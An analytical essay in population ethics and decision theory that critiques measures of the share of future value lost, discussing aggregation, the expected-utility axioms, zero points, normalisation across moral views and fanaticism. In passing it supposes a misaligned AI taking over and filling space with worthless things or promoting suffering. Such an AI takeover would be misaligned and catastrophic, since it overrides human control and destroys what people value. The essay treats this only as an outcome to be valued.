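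Whether this kind of theory is easygoing overall depends on how it combines good and bad things. One unit of good, defined as a common-sense utopia around a single star, is worth 0.5, and one unit of bad is worth −0.5. Separate aggregation applies the formula to the goods and the bads separately and adds the results. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the formula to the difference.

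| World | Goods and bads separately | Goods and bads jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units of good, no bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10^22 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 units of good, 10 of bad | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The last two worlds fill about as many stars as humanity could ever reach. With separate aggregation, one star system's worth of bad things halves the value of everything else, and ten systems' worth removes over 90% of it. One system is about one part in 10^22 of the total. The same share of global wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. On a theory of this kind, a future needs relatively little good to be highly valuable, but it must contain almost nothing bad.

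Joint aggregation avoids that result but leads to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. Suppose a world contains a million galaxies of bads that exactly cancel a larger number of galaxies of goods, so the world is as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star then raises the world's value to 0.5. It seems absurd that one star could make so much difference to a world of that size. A higher upper limit would make the jump smaller, but value would then grow almost linearly, and the theory would again be fussy about scale. If value has no lower limit, joint theories may also favour extinction, since a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

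Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing theories are probably wrong. Their survey supports this only to the extent that scale-tipping and violations of dominance count against a theory more than its implications about particular futures count in its favour. Someone who is surer that common-sense utopia would be a great success than of any formula might accept scale-tipping as the smaller problem. And even if nearly all theories imply a large loss, they do so for incompatible reasons, so their agreement on the number gives no guidance about what to do. A linear totalist and someone who aggregates goods and bads separately could both report a 95% loss, but the totalist would want humanity to settle more galaxies and use them better, while the other could want above all to eliminate the last traces of suffering, even if that means staying small.

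### What a consistent ranking requires

Defenders of the measure can say that only some theories of value are fussy, and that the measure doesn't depend on any one theory. MacAskill denies that his approach requires consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. He thinks outcomes matter alongside other considerations, such as limits on what people may do and special obligations to those alive now. His approach also doesn't require objective moral facts, since people who deny that there are any can take "value" to mean the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. But each share of value lost is then relative to somebody's preferences, so two people who report different shares may not be disagreeing.

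The more formal version of the reply is that the measure works for any theory that meets the four conditions of expected utility theory. Many theories besides totalism meet them, but some that critics favour do not.

In a note to their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness, the condition that a theory can rank any two prospects, "a very substantive assumption". Many people would find a small society of free humans and a vast society of digital minds too different to compare. If the two were equally valuable, a slight improvement to the human society would make it better than the digital one. But many people would still find the two hard to rank, which suggests that they were not equal to begin with.

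The measure can still be useful when some futures are incomparable. Suppose we compare a future with gambles that offer some chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The future is better than gambles with less than a 20% chance of the best outcome, worse than those with more than a 70% chance, and incomparable with those in between. Its value is then a range from 0.2 to 0.7, and the share lost is between 30% and 80%. Erik Carlson, whose work Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, has shown that some incomplete rankings still allow ordinary numerical measurement.

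Person-affecting views cause a more serious problem, because they often make extinction hard to compare with other outcomes. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Suppose this neutrality means that adding a person is exactly as good as not adding one. A world without Ann is then as good as a world where Ann has a life worth 50, and also as good as one where she has a life worth 80. So the two worlds with Ann are equally good, even though she is much better off in one. A defender of neutrality can avoid this by treating worlds with and without Ann as incomparable, but that means giving up completeness. Many futures then become incomparable with extinction, so extinction can't serve as the zero point for measuring them.

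Kieran Setiya raised the issue of neutrality in a 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. The book's case for creating happy future people depends on rejecting neutrality. Another critic, Simon Knutsson, thinks philosophers published largely correct answers in population ethics long ago. He does not share the common view that the field is exceptionally difficult and full of paradoxes, but that it is still paramount to ensure that enormous happy populations exist.

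Continuity fails for anyone who believes that nothing can outweigh some evils. Suppose any chance of a world with slavery, however small, makes a prospect worse than a guaranteed dull world without slavery. Then no gamble between a wonderful future and the world with slavery is exactly as good as the dull world, and no ordinary number can express how bad the world with slavery is.

Many rights-based views allow outcomes to be ranked in the usual way, because someone can think that violating a person's rights would lead to a better outcome and still think it wrong. The measure has difficulty with theories that count rights violations as infinitely bad parts of an outcome, or on which no outcome can be impartially better than another. MacAskill expects even radical opponents of consequentialism to need some substitute for "better", because otherwise they could not say that a trillion tortured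 people would be worse than a billion slightly unhappy ones. That seems right, but a substitute that handles extreme cases may not be precise enough to determine whether a future is worth 0.1 or 0.6.

A well-known objection to independence concerns fairness. Suppose two people need the only dose of a medicine, and giving it to either would be equally good. Independence implies that mixing two equally good prospects adds no value, so tossing a coin would be no better than simply giving the dose to one of them. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a chance.

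Caution can conflict with independence too. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists aversion to risk and to ambiguous probabilities among the possible grounds for resisting the usual case for reducing existential risk. Caution also affects how we should read the scale. Suppose someone thinks the best feasible future contains ten times as much good as common-sense utopia, but would give up a guaranteed utopia only for a gamble with at least a 95% chance of the best future. If we define value by gambles, utopia is worth 0.95 and humanity loses 5% by settling for it, whereas it loses 90% if we compare the amount of good in each future. The 95% reflects this person's caution as well as their view of how good the two futures are.

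The defenders are therefore right that the measure doesn't covertly assume totalism. But no published figure is neutral, because the formula produces no number until someone supplies a theory of value, and the choice of theory can move the result from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Anyone who reports a share of value lost should say which theory it assumes.

### MacAskill's alternative to the total view

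MacAskill does not wholly accept the total view. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, he finds the arguments for it fairly strong but its implications hard to accept. One implication is that the best use of resources would be to make endless copies of a few kinds of being. He calls this the monoculture problem, and it affects almost every standard theory of value.

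MacAskill thinks a world gains value from the range of good experiences in it, as well as from people's levels of welfare, and he argues for this by comparing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent lives, all different. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are identical copies of the best-off person in Variety. Raising everyone in Variety to the welfare of that best-off person must be an improvement, because some people gain and nobody loses. The improved world has the same number of people at the same level of welfare as Homogeneity. If only levels of welfare matter, the two are equally good, so Homogeneity is better than the original Variety, which MacAskill finds hard to believe.

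On the Saturation View, all possible types of experience are arranged by similarity, like the hues on a colour wheel. Each good experience adds value at its own location and in a small area around it. The more value an area already has, the less each further experience adds, and no area can exceed a maximum. The value of a world is the total value from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones.

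A toy version of the theory has a three-by-three grid of cells, each worth at most 1. Copies of a single type can give value to at most six cells, so a universe of identical happiness machines is worth less than 6, while a varied universe can approach 9. The universe of identical machines therefore loses at least a third of the possible value. The loss is much larger in the full theory, because MacAskill suggests that approaching the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. A universe of identical machines would lose almost all possible value.

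The small civilisation would also do badly on this view. Suppose each experience can light at most one part in 10^24 of the landscape, and a hundred billion people have a billion experiences each. Together they light at most 10^20 × 10^-24, or 0.01%, of the landscape. If the best feasible future could light most of it, the small civilisation would lose at least about 99.98% of the achievable value. MacAskill expects the view to behave almost like totalism for small or varied populations. So his alternative changes which futures are best, but does little to make good ones easier to reach.

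MacAskill's view could also leave the measure undefined. In an infinite universe, alien civilisations may already have realised all the value that experiences can add. On the simplest version of the view, nothing humanity did could then add any value. Extinction and the best feasible future would be equally good, and the formula would divide zero by zero. MacAskill prefers a version in which further experiences still add infinitesimal amounts of value. He considers suffering the most serious difficulty for his view, because if the badness of suffering also levels off, adding more suffering to a world that already contains enough of it hardly makes things worse.

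Some critics reject the idea that variety has value in itself. *The Reified Referent* quotes Elliott Thornley's objection that "no one benefits from this variety". MacAskill answers that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world and doesn't mean that each person in Variety is better off. Anyone who thinks value must always be value for somebody will not accept this answer.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* goes further and rejects computing the value of a future from outside. It argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth caring about by living in different ways. It draws on John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living" and Karl Popper's argument that nobody can anticipate today what people will only know tomorrow. On this view, a theorist who draws up the landscape in advance must assume the results of experiments nobody has yet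 run. Cosmos Institute adds that MacAskill, by his own admission, adjusts his landscape to fit his intuitions.

This objection also applies to the benchmark, since the best feasible future may contain goods that nobody has yet imagined. MacAskill himself thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and he recommends aiming for a society that can work it out. But this ignorance makes it harder to see how anyone could know that humanity will achieve 10% of the best feasible value rather than 1% or 40%. Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others, so its argument counts mainly against precise figures and leaves room for rough comparisons.

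### Errors within the total view

Thorstad instead grants totalism and a broadly consequentialist way of valuing acts for the sake of argument, and criticises the calculations, including Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom gets this figure by multiplying 10^16 possible future lives by 10^-8. Thorstad points out that the 10^-8 is a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. To have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, so Bostrom's reduction in cumulative risk would require an enormous cut in the risk per century.

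He also objects that many estimates ignore background risk, meaning the other dangers that would remain after people had dealt with one of them. A civilisation saved from one catastrophe may soon fall to another. Thorstad recalculates a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that put the cost at between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. With an overall risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. (He restricts these models to extinction and leaves out other existential catastrophes.)

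The same reasoning applies to the share of future value lost. Suppose each century is equally valuable and the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century. Humanity can expect to survive another four centuries, and removing all the risk this century would raise that to only five. If the risk were 1% per century, humanity could expect 99 centuries, with about 25 times as much value as at 20%.

The share lost hardly reflects this difference, because the benchmark also changes with the risk. With a 20% risk, a future at the 99.99th percentile lasts about 41 centuries, and the share lost is 1 − 4/41, or 90%. With a 1% risk, it lasts about 916 centuries, and the share lost is 1 − 99/916, or 89%. Because a much safer civilisation gets almost the same score, even a convinced totalist should not rely on the percentage alone. If risk fell permanently to a very low level after this century, as some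 longtermists expect, the model would no longer apply and surviving this century would be far more valuable.

### What extinction-based measures assume

Defenders can answer the whole objection by pointing out that P(doom) also depends on a theory of value. To explain why extinction matters so much more than other disasters, we have to say what it would destroy. Greaves notes that totalism naturally implies that premature extinction would be enormously bad, but that the implications of person-affecting views are less clear. Theories that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may not count extinction as bad at all. Some people argue that human extinction would be a net benefit because of what humans do to other animals.

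Other philosophers think extinction would be bad for reasons that have little to do with how many happy lives it would prevent. Samuel Scheffler emphasises people's attachment to humanity and their wish for the things they value to continue after them. Johann Frick argues that humanity has value in its own right, which gives us reason to preserve it even if we have no general reason to create happy people. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably object to it. People who never exist cannot object, so she thinks causing extinction is wrong only because of its effects on existing people, such as pain, early death or despair.

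These theories give very different sizes for the loss from human extinction. If only the living count, the loss would be about eight billion lives cut short. On the total view, with Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, it would be more than a million times greater. Parfit's judgement that killing the last 1% of people would be far worse than killing the first 99% also depends on counting people who would never be born.

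When P(doom) means the probability that everyone dies, it depends less on a theory of value than the share of future value lost does. Two forecasters can agree that this probability is 10% while disagreeing completely about why the outcome would be bad. Nearly all of these theories condemn a sudden and violent extinction, if only because of the deaths, so the forecast is useful to people with very different values. The share of future value lost cannot be calculated until someone chooses a theory. Defenders of that measure have a stronger case that P(doom) also assumes a theory when it means the probability of an existential catastrophe in the broad sense. Deciding whether a stagnant or oppressive world has lost most of humanity's potential requires a view about what that potential was worth.

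## Futures worse than extinction and disagreement between moral views

Percentages of value depend on where zero is set, and moral views don't come with a fixed zero. Temperature scales have the same problem. A temperature of 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C, because 0°C doesn't mean an absence of heat. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50, so the ratio between them is different.

Suppose extinction has value 0, the best feasible future has value 1, and the expected value of the future is 0.08, so 92% is lost. Moving the zero to the worst feasible future, which was worth −1 on the old scale, while keeping the best at 1, raises extinction to 0.5 and the expected value to 0.54. The formula then gives a loss of 46%, even though judgments about how good each future would be have not changed.

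Critics can therefore object that the measure's figures depend on where zero is set, and that this choice is not merely technical. Setting extinction at zero makes a 100% loss sound like the worst possible outcome, although some futures would be far worse. It also makes figures from different moral views look comparable when they may have no common unit.

### Fixing the zero

Greaves avoids a privileged zero by measuring value as a difference from immediate and painless extinction. The share of future value lost can use the same device:

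share lost = (V∗ − E[V]) / (V∗ − V_X)

V_X is the value of that extinction. Changing the zero or the unit no longer changes the result. On the second scale above, the formula gives (1 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.5), which is 92% again.

This deals with the arbitrary zero, but extinction is still the reference point and needs to be defined more exactly than it usually is. In the online discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, a reader, OscarD, pointed out that a violent and painful extinction would have negative value, while extinction after a billion pleasant years would have positive value. MacAskill agreed that the essay should at least have said "near-term extinction", and that an outcome worth exactly zero would need a very specific definition.

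Forethought thinks there is perhaps about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. In that case, extinction would leave resources for the aliens, but an AI that took over and filled space with something worthless, such as paperclips, would take some of those resources from them. Suppose the aliens would have created value of 0.05 and the AI prevents half of it. The takeover is then worth −0.025, well outside the range from −0.001 to 0.001 that Forethought counts as a near-total loss, so preventing the takeover would no longer count as work on Surviving.

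Forethought addresses this by moving the zero point to a takeover of this kind. Extinction is then worth 0.025 and the best feasible future 1.025, so extinction loses about 98% of the possible value instead of 100%. Either zero point is workable, but readers need to know which one a forecaster used.

### Losses above 100%

The gamble method used to value ordinary futures also works for futures worse than extinction. We look for a probability p such that a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future, and the bad future otherwise, is exactly as good as extinction. If the bad future is worth w, then p + (1 − p)w = 0, so w = −p / (1 − p). Someone who would need at least a 50% chance of the best future to accept the gamble values the bad future at −1. Someone who would need 90% values it at −9, and someone who would need 99.99% values it at about −10,000.

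A future worth −1 has a share lost of 200%, and one worth −9 has a share lost of 1,000%. The arithmetic is sound, since an investor who borrows money can also lose more than they put in. But "share" is a poor word for a loss above 100%, because a share can't be more than the whole.

Averaging is a bigger problem than the large percentages. A future certain to be worth 0.4 loses 60% of the best feasible value. So does a prospect with a 70% chance of a future worth 1 and a 30% chance of one worth −1, because its expected value is also 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A reader who sees only the 60% can't tell whether to expect a fairly good world or a substantial chance of a terrible one.

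Defenders can reply that the two prospects are equally good, because the numbers come from comparisons between gambles. Anyone who thinks the risky prospect is worse must value the terrible future at less than −1. If they value it at −4, for example, the risky prospect is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, a loss of 150%. The measure can therefore express any degree of concern about terrible futures, but only if the forecaster shares it. A reader who is more worried than the forecaster can't correct the published figure without knowing how likely the terrible futures are.

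The same difficulty affects Flourishing, the average value of the future if humanity survives. MacAskill includes "s-risks", meaning risks of astronomical amounts of suffering, in Flourishing, although his essays focus on improving good futures. A Flourishing of 0.1 could mean that every future in which humanity survives is worth 0.1, or that there is a 55% chance of the best feasible future and a 45% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good.

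In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should get roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods. If the best feasible future were worth 1 and the worst −4, a 20% chance of the worst would cancel out an 80% chance of the best. If the worst were worth −10, a chance of about 9% would cancel out a 91% chance of the best. He still suspects that working towards better futures deserves higher priority than reducing s-risks, partly because he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and partly because s-risks are hard to reduce.

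Forethought assumes that Flourishing is positive, so that raising the chance of survival does good. If Surviving were 0.8 and Flourishing −0.1, expected value would be −0.08 and the share lost would be 108%. Extinction would reduce the share lost to 100%, which counts as an improvement. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* models the value of humanity's future as its average value multiplied by its duration. In a discussion of it, MacAskill pointed out that the average could lie anywhere between 100% and −100%, and that a misaligned AI that promotes suffering would be much worse than one that promotes something worthless. Ord accepted that vastly negative futures are a limitation of his model, because a catastrophe of that kind may be followed by a long period that matters a great deal.

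The toy model in which value is a product of factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures worse than extinction. One forum critic called this a major mistake, because humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe, ignore the interests of digital beings or punish wrongdoers excessively. If it did, giving humanity more power could do harm.

Suppose one of the five factors can fall anywhere between −0.2 and 1. A sixth of all futures are then worse than extinction, but the average value only drops from 0.031 to 0.025. The average can barely change when futures worse than extinction become possible, if most of them are small or only slightly bad. But the model can't just allow every factor to be negative. If happiness and freedom each scored −0.5, their product would be +0.25, and a world of miserable slaves would count as good.

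### When extinction would not be a loss

The formula works only if the best feasible future is better than extinction. Someone who thinks that only suffering matters, and that every feasible future contains some, will deny that it is. If they value the best feasible future at −2, the expected future at −10 and extinction at 0, the formula gives 1 − (−10)/(−2) = −4, a loss of −400%, which looks like a huge gain. Extinction gets a loss of 100%, although this person considers it the best outcome available.

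On other views, the best feasible future is better than extinction, but the future is worse than extinction on average. OscarD suggested a variable-value view on which extra people soon stop adding much to a good world but never stop making a bad one worse. MacAskill replied that this was a version of a view first proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, and that it would probably give near-term extinction a very positive expected value compared with survival. The measure reflects this implication correctly. If the future is worth −0.5 on average, the loss is 150%, and extinction would reduce it to 100%. The implication may be a reason to reject the view itself.

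Greaves accepts that her definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction would be very bad. People who don't think it would be may still want to call a permanent global dictatorship an existential catastrophe, so they need a different benchmark. If their reason is the harm that humans do to other animals, she suggests considering only the value of human lives. If the lives of future humans are worth 100 and their effects on animals −120, extinction would be an improvement of 20. A dictatorship that reduced the value of human lives to 5, without changing anything for animals, would destroy 95% of that value and so count as a catastrophe. Greaves leaves open how to choose a benchmark in other cases, since the best choice depends on why someone thinks extinction would not be bad.

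### Three moral views and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the disagreement with three utilitarian views. The unbounded view sets no limit on how good or bad a world can be. The second view limits both, and the third limits only how good a world can be. The value −10,000 stands for any very large negative number.

They then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. The last two rows of the table give the expected values.

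| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999 |

Choosing safety loses 95% of the possible value on the unbounded view and 23% on the other two. Choosing the upside loses 40% on the unbounded view and one of the others, but about 100,000% on the view that is bounded only above. Almost all of that last loss comes from the 10% chance of the worst future. On that view, even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the worst future would cancel out a near-certainty of the best one.

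For someone who finds all three views equally plausible, the simplest method is to average the rows. Common-sense utopia then scores 0.533, the safety-focused option 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333, so safety easily beats the upside. If we leave out the view that is bounded only above, the averages are 0.41 for safety and 0.6 for the upside, and the ranking reverses. Even someone otherwise certain of the unbounded view would prefer safety if they gave the view bounded only above more than about a one in 1,800 chance of being true.

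### Putting the views on one scale

Taking the simple average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on all three views. Nothing in the views supports this, because each view determines only how its own gaps compare with each other, not how they compare with the gaps on another view. Normalising the views means choosing a common scale for them, and Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss several ways to do this.

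We could equalise the gap between the worst future and extinction across moral views, or the gap between the worst and best futures, instead of the gap between extinction and the best future. Variance normalisation starts from a probability distribution over outcomes and rescales the views so that their values all have the same standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. The usual argument for this is that it doesn't make the stakes higher in general for one view than for another.

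A fourth approach compares the views in pairs. On both the unbounded view and the view that is bounded only above, a world's badness grows in proportion to the bad things in it, so it seems reasonable to give the worst future the same value on both. To do this, we multiply every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two bounded views differ only about very bad futures, so we can assume that the gap between extinction and the best future is the same on both. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others.

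The next table shows the share of the best feasible value lost under each method, using the numbers above and equal confidence in each view. Shares are measured on the combined scale, where extinction has a value of zero. Variance normalisation appears twice because it depends on the probabilities chosen for the four outcomes. In the first case, all four are equally likely. In the second, the best future has a 10% chance, common-sense utopia 45%, extinction 44.9% and the worst future 0.1%.

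| Method | Loss with the safety-focused option | Loss with the upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gap from extinction to best | 47% | 33,370% |
| Equal gap from worst to extinction | 59% | 45% |
| Equal gap from worst to best | 59% | 50% |
| Variance, equal chances | 61% | 49% |
| Variance, worst future very unlikely | 65% | 96% |
| Pairwise comparison | 95% | 50% |

Two methods favour safety and four favour the upside, though every row uses the same moral views, confidence in them and chances for each option. Using their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that variance normalisation puts safety only slightly ahead and pairwise comparison puts the upside far ahead.

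Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the methods that equalise a gap between two fixed outcomes, including the simple average. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. Keeping the gap between extinction and the best future at 1 would have meant dividing the value of saving a single planet by the same factor. The unbounded view would then have lost almost all its influence over choices on that scale, only because more of what is valuable on that view turned out to be achievable. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this absurd, and it's hard to disagree.

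The argument also counts against averaging shares of future value lost across moral views, because the share uses the gap between extinction and the best future as its unit. MacAskill says in the forum discussion that this normalisation only seems natural because of the notation. The unit isn't a problem within a single view. If a larger universe makes the best feasible future better, the percentage lost rises for any given future that is better than extinction, but two actions whose effects are of known size still compare the same way.

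Neither of the remaining methods is clearly right. Variance normalisation can give the opposite result when the probabilities change, as the table shows, and it isn't obvious whose probabilities it should use. Pairwise comparison relies on intuitions about where two theories agree, though in this example the choice of intuition doesn't affect the result much. If we assume that the unbounded view agrees with the others about common-sense utopia instead of about the worst future, the losses are 95% for safety and 52% for the upside, almost the same as before.

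Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that both these methods give the unbounded view more weight than the simple average does, at least in choices between futures better than extinction. But they add that, before knowing what the universe is like, a supporter of the unbounded view might want to reserve most of its influence for possible worlds with far more to gain than ours. The view would then have little influence in our world.

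### When one number is enough

A single figure can be defended if it comes from one stated moral view, with a stated zero and benchmark. An average across several views is harder to defend because it also requires a method for comparing them, and experts don't agree on one. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2019), an article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, argues that people can reasonably accept many different comparisons between theories, so practical conclusions don't follow straightforwardly from moral uncertainty. Reporting the loss separately for each view avoids this problem but loses the convenience of a single number.

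We can make some decisions without a common scale. Suppose we could change the upside-focused option so that its 10% chance of the worst future became an extra 10% chance of extinction. The new option would be worth 0.7 on all three views. That is more than the original is worth on any of them, so the new option would be better however we weighted the views. We need a common scale only when the views disagree about which option is better, and the combined figure then depends on the method that people are most likely to dispute.

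## Whether the measure recommends reckless gambles

Suppose there are two ways to manage the arrival of advanced AI. The first carries a 10% risk of extinction, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity survives, is 0.10. The second carries a 20% risk but leads to better institutions, so Flourishing is 0.12. The first is worth 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.090 and the second 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, so the expected share of future value lost is 91% with the first and 90.4% with the second. The second is therefore better by this measure, even though it adds 800 million expected deaths if extinction would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive.

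Critics can object that the measure therefore recommends gambling with everyone's life. Defenders can answer that a measure doesn't recommend anything without a decision rule, such as always choosing the option with the smallest expected share lost. But MacAskill comes close to applying that rule when he uses shares of value to compare priorities, so defenders can't ignore its implications.

### Accepting more risk for a better future

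Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) divides the effect of an action into two parts. Existential impact is the change in the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, multiplied by the value a surviving future would have had without the action. Trajectory impact is the new chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the change in the value of surviving. In the example, the extra risk lowers expected value by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 and the better institutions raise it by 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, so the net gain is 0.006.

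The table shows how good the future would have to become to make up for higher risks, starting from a 10% risk and a Flourishing of 0.10.

| Risk of extinction | Flourishing needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1125 |
| 40% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.225 |
| 80% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.9 |

The rule allows so much risk because Flourishing starts low. If Flourishing were 0.9, survival would already secure most of the possible value, and even a perfect future would justify raising the risk from 10% to at most 19%. The rule is therefore reckless mainly when combined with a pessimistic estimate of the ordinary future, such as MacAskill's 5–10%.

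Moorhouse and MacAskill's gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction has the same structure. Eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.54 and ranks above any guaranteed future worth less than that. People can find this troubling without considering exotic probabilities or an infinite universe, since a 40% chance that everyone dies is easy to understand.

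### Why a scale from 0 to 1 does not prevent fanaticism

A scale ending at 1 can still allow fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of an enormous good over the certainty of a large one, even though no prize looks enormous on it. Dividing every value by the same constant leaves every ranking unchanged, just as expressing lottery prizes as fractions of the jackpot doesn't change which ticket is the better buy. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives a definition that applies on any scale. A theory is fanatical if, for any probability above zero and any guaranteed amount of value, it ranks some larger amount with that probability above the guarantee.

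On this measure, a guaranteed future worth a share s of the best feasible future is worse than a gamble that offers a greater than s chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. If value is linear in resources, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way has an s of one in 20 billion. A gamble with a one in 10 billion chance of the best feasible future would then count as twice as good, although it would almost certainly end in extinction.

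Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of common-sense utopia. They say that linear views would rate the gamble as vastly more valuable, which can make such views seem fanatical. Elsewhere they give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, as a stand-in for a very small number. At that value the gamble would be worse than utopia, because its expected value is only about 0.00001. A more realistic value for utopia is far smaller. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of star systems within reach at about 10^22. If common-sense utopia uses one of them, and the best feasible future uses all of them equally well, utopia is worth 10^-22. The gamble is then nearly 10^17 times as good.

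*Beyond Existential Risk* reports the opposite intuition, that no possible future is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. Taken at face value, this means no future is more than a thousand times as good as common-sense utopia. That would rule out linear views, but someone who shares the intuition can still have a very demanding benchmark, because common-sense utopia could still lose up to 99.9% of the possible value.

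Values on the scale can exceed 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, so one future in ten thousand is better, and the definition doesn't limit how much better. If those futures were worth 20,000 on average, they would add 2 to the expected value, and the share lost would be below −100%. A forecaster who takes very unlikely possibilities seriously, such as new physics that allows life to last far longer, could find that those possibilities determine the whole figure.

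### The case for and against fanaticism

Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then with one for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a one in 10^21 chance of working.

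Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for evaluating such prospects must do at least one of three things. It can be reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical, and favor the last ticket. It can be timid and reject one of the trades, so that no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They are not inclined to accept the last option but don't discuss it at length.

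The paradox gives the measure less support than it may seem to. Ten tenfold increases would turn one galaxy into 10 billion, half of all those humanity could affect, and on the devil's terms this would lower the probability of success by only about 1%. Someone could accept all these trades and still refuse to exchange a guaranteed Milky Way civilisation for a one in 10 billion chance of the best feasible future, because the trades would use up the available galaxies long before the probability became tiny. The paradox doesn't establish how much probability each extra galaxy is worth, which we would need to know to defend that exchange.

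Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism. His main example compares spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life with spending it on research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He thinks the research is better even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. He assumes that totalism is true, but not that we should maximise expected value.

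One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns scale. Suppose that for some tiny probability and some guaranteed amount of value, no prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the guaranteed amount. Either this changes when we multiply all the values by the same number, even though the choice has the same structure, or it holds for every guaranteed amount, however small. In the second case, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that any benefit at the higher one, however small, is at least as good as any benefit at the lower one, however large. Wilkinson finds both results absurd.

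Another argument assumes that events in ancient Egypt shouldn't affect what we ought to do now if we can't affect them. Suppose we prefer a small certain benefit to a gamble with a one in a billion chance of an enormous one. For a totalist, the value of the world includes what happened in Egypt, and we may be very uncertain how good or bad that was. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, the gamble gives us a better chance of reaching any given total than the certain benefit does. The certain benefit makes a difference only if everything else falls just short of that total, which is very unlikely when everything else could have almost any value. Stochastic dominance, a principle that even many critics of expected value accept, then requires us to choose the gamble.

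So people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on how uncertain they are about Egypt. In Wilkinson's other version, they are uncertain about the ancient Indus Valley and could resolve that uncertainty with years of research. Until they do the research, they must prefer the gamble to the certain benefit, even though they already know that they would stop preferring it whatever they discovered.

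Christian Tarsney's work on stochastic dominance develops the same mechanism. He would not require people to maximise expected value, only to avoid dominated options, which by itself would let them refuse many long shots. But Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets already makes many gambles dominant, at least down to probabilities of one in a billion, so the rule limits expected value less than it first appears to. The one in 10 billion gamble against a Milky Way civilisation is below that figure, though Wilkinson thinks the argument probably extends a good deal lower.

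Fanaticism has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas use it to build a general version of the St Petersburg game, a gamble with ever larger prizes at ever smaller probabilities. The first prize can be anything. The second is so large that a one in two chance of it is better than the first for certain, the third is so large that a one in four chance of it is better than the second, and so on without end. The gamble that offers all these chances is better than every prize it could pay out. If we hold two tickets for this gamble and learn what the first has won, we'll want to swap the winnings for the second ticket, whatever they are, even though neither ticket was better to begin with. Fanaticism also implies that any chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite good.

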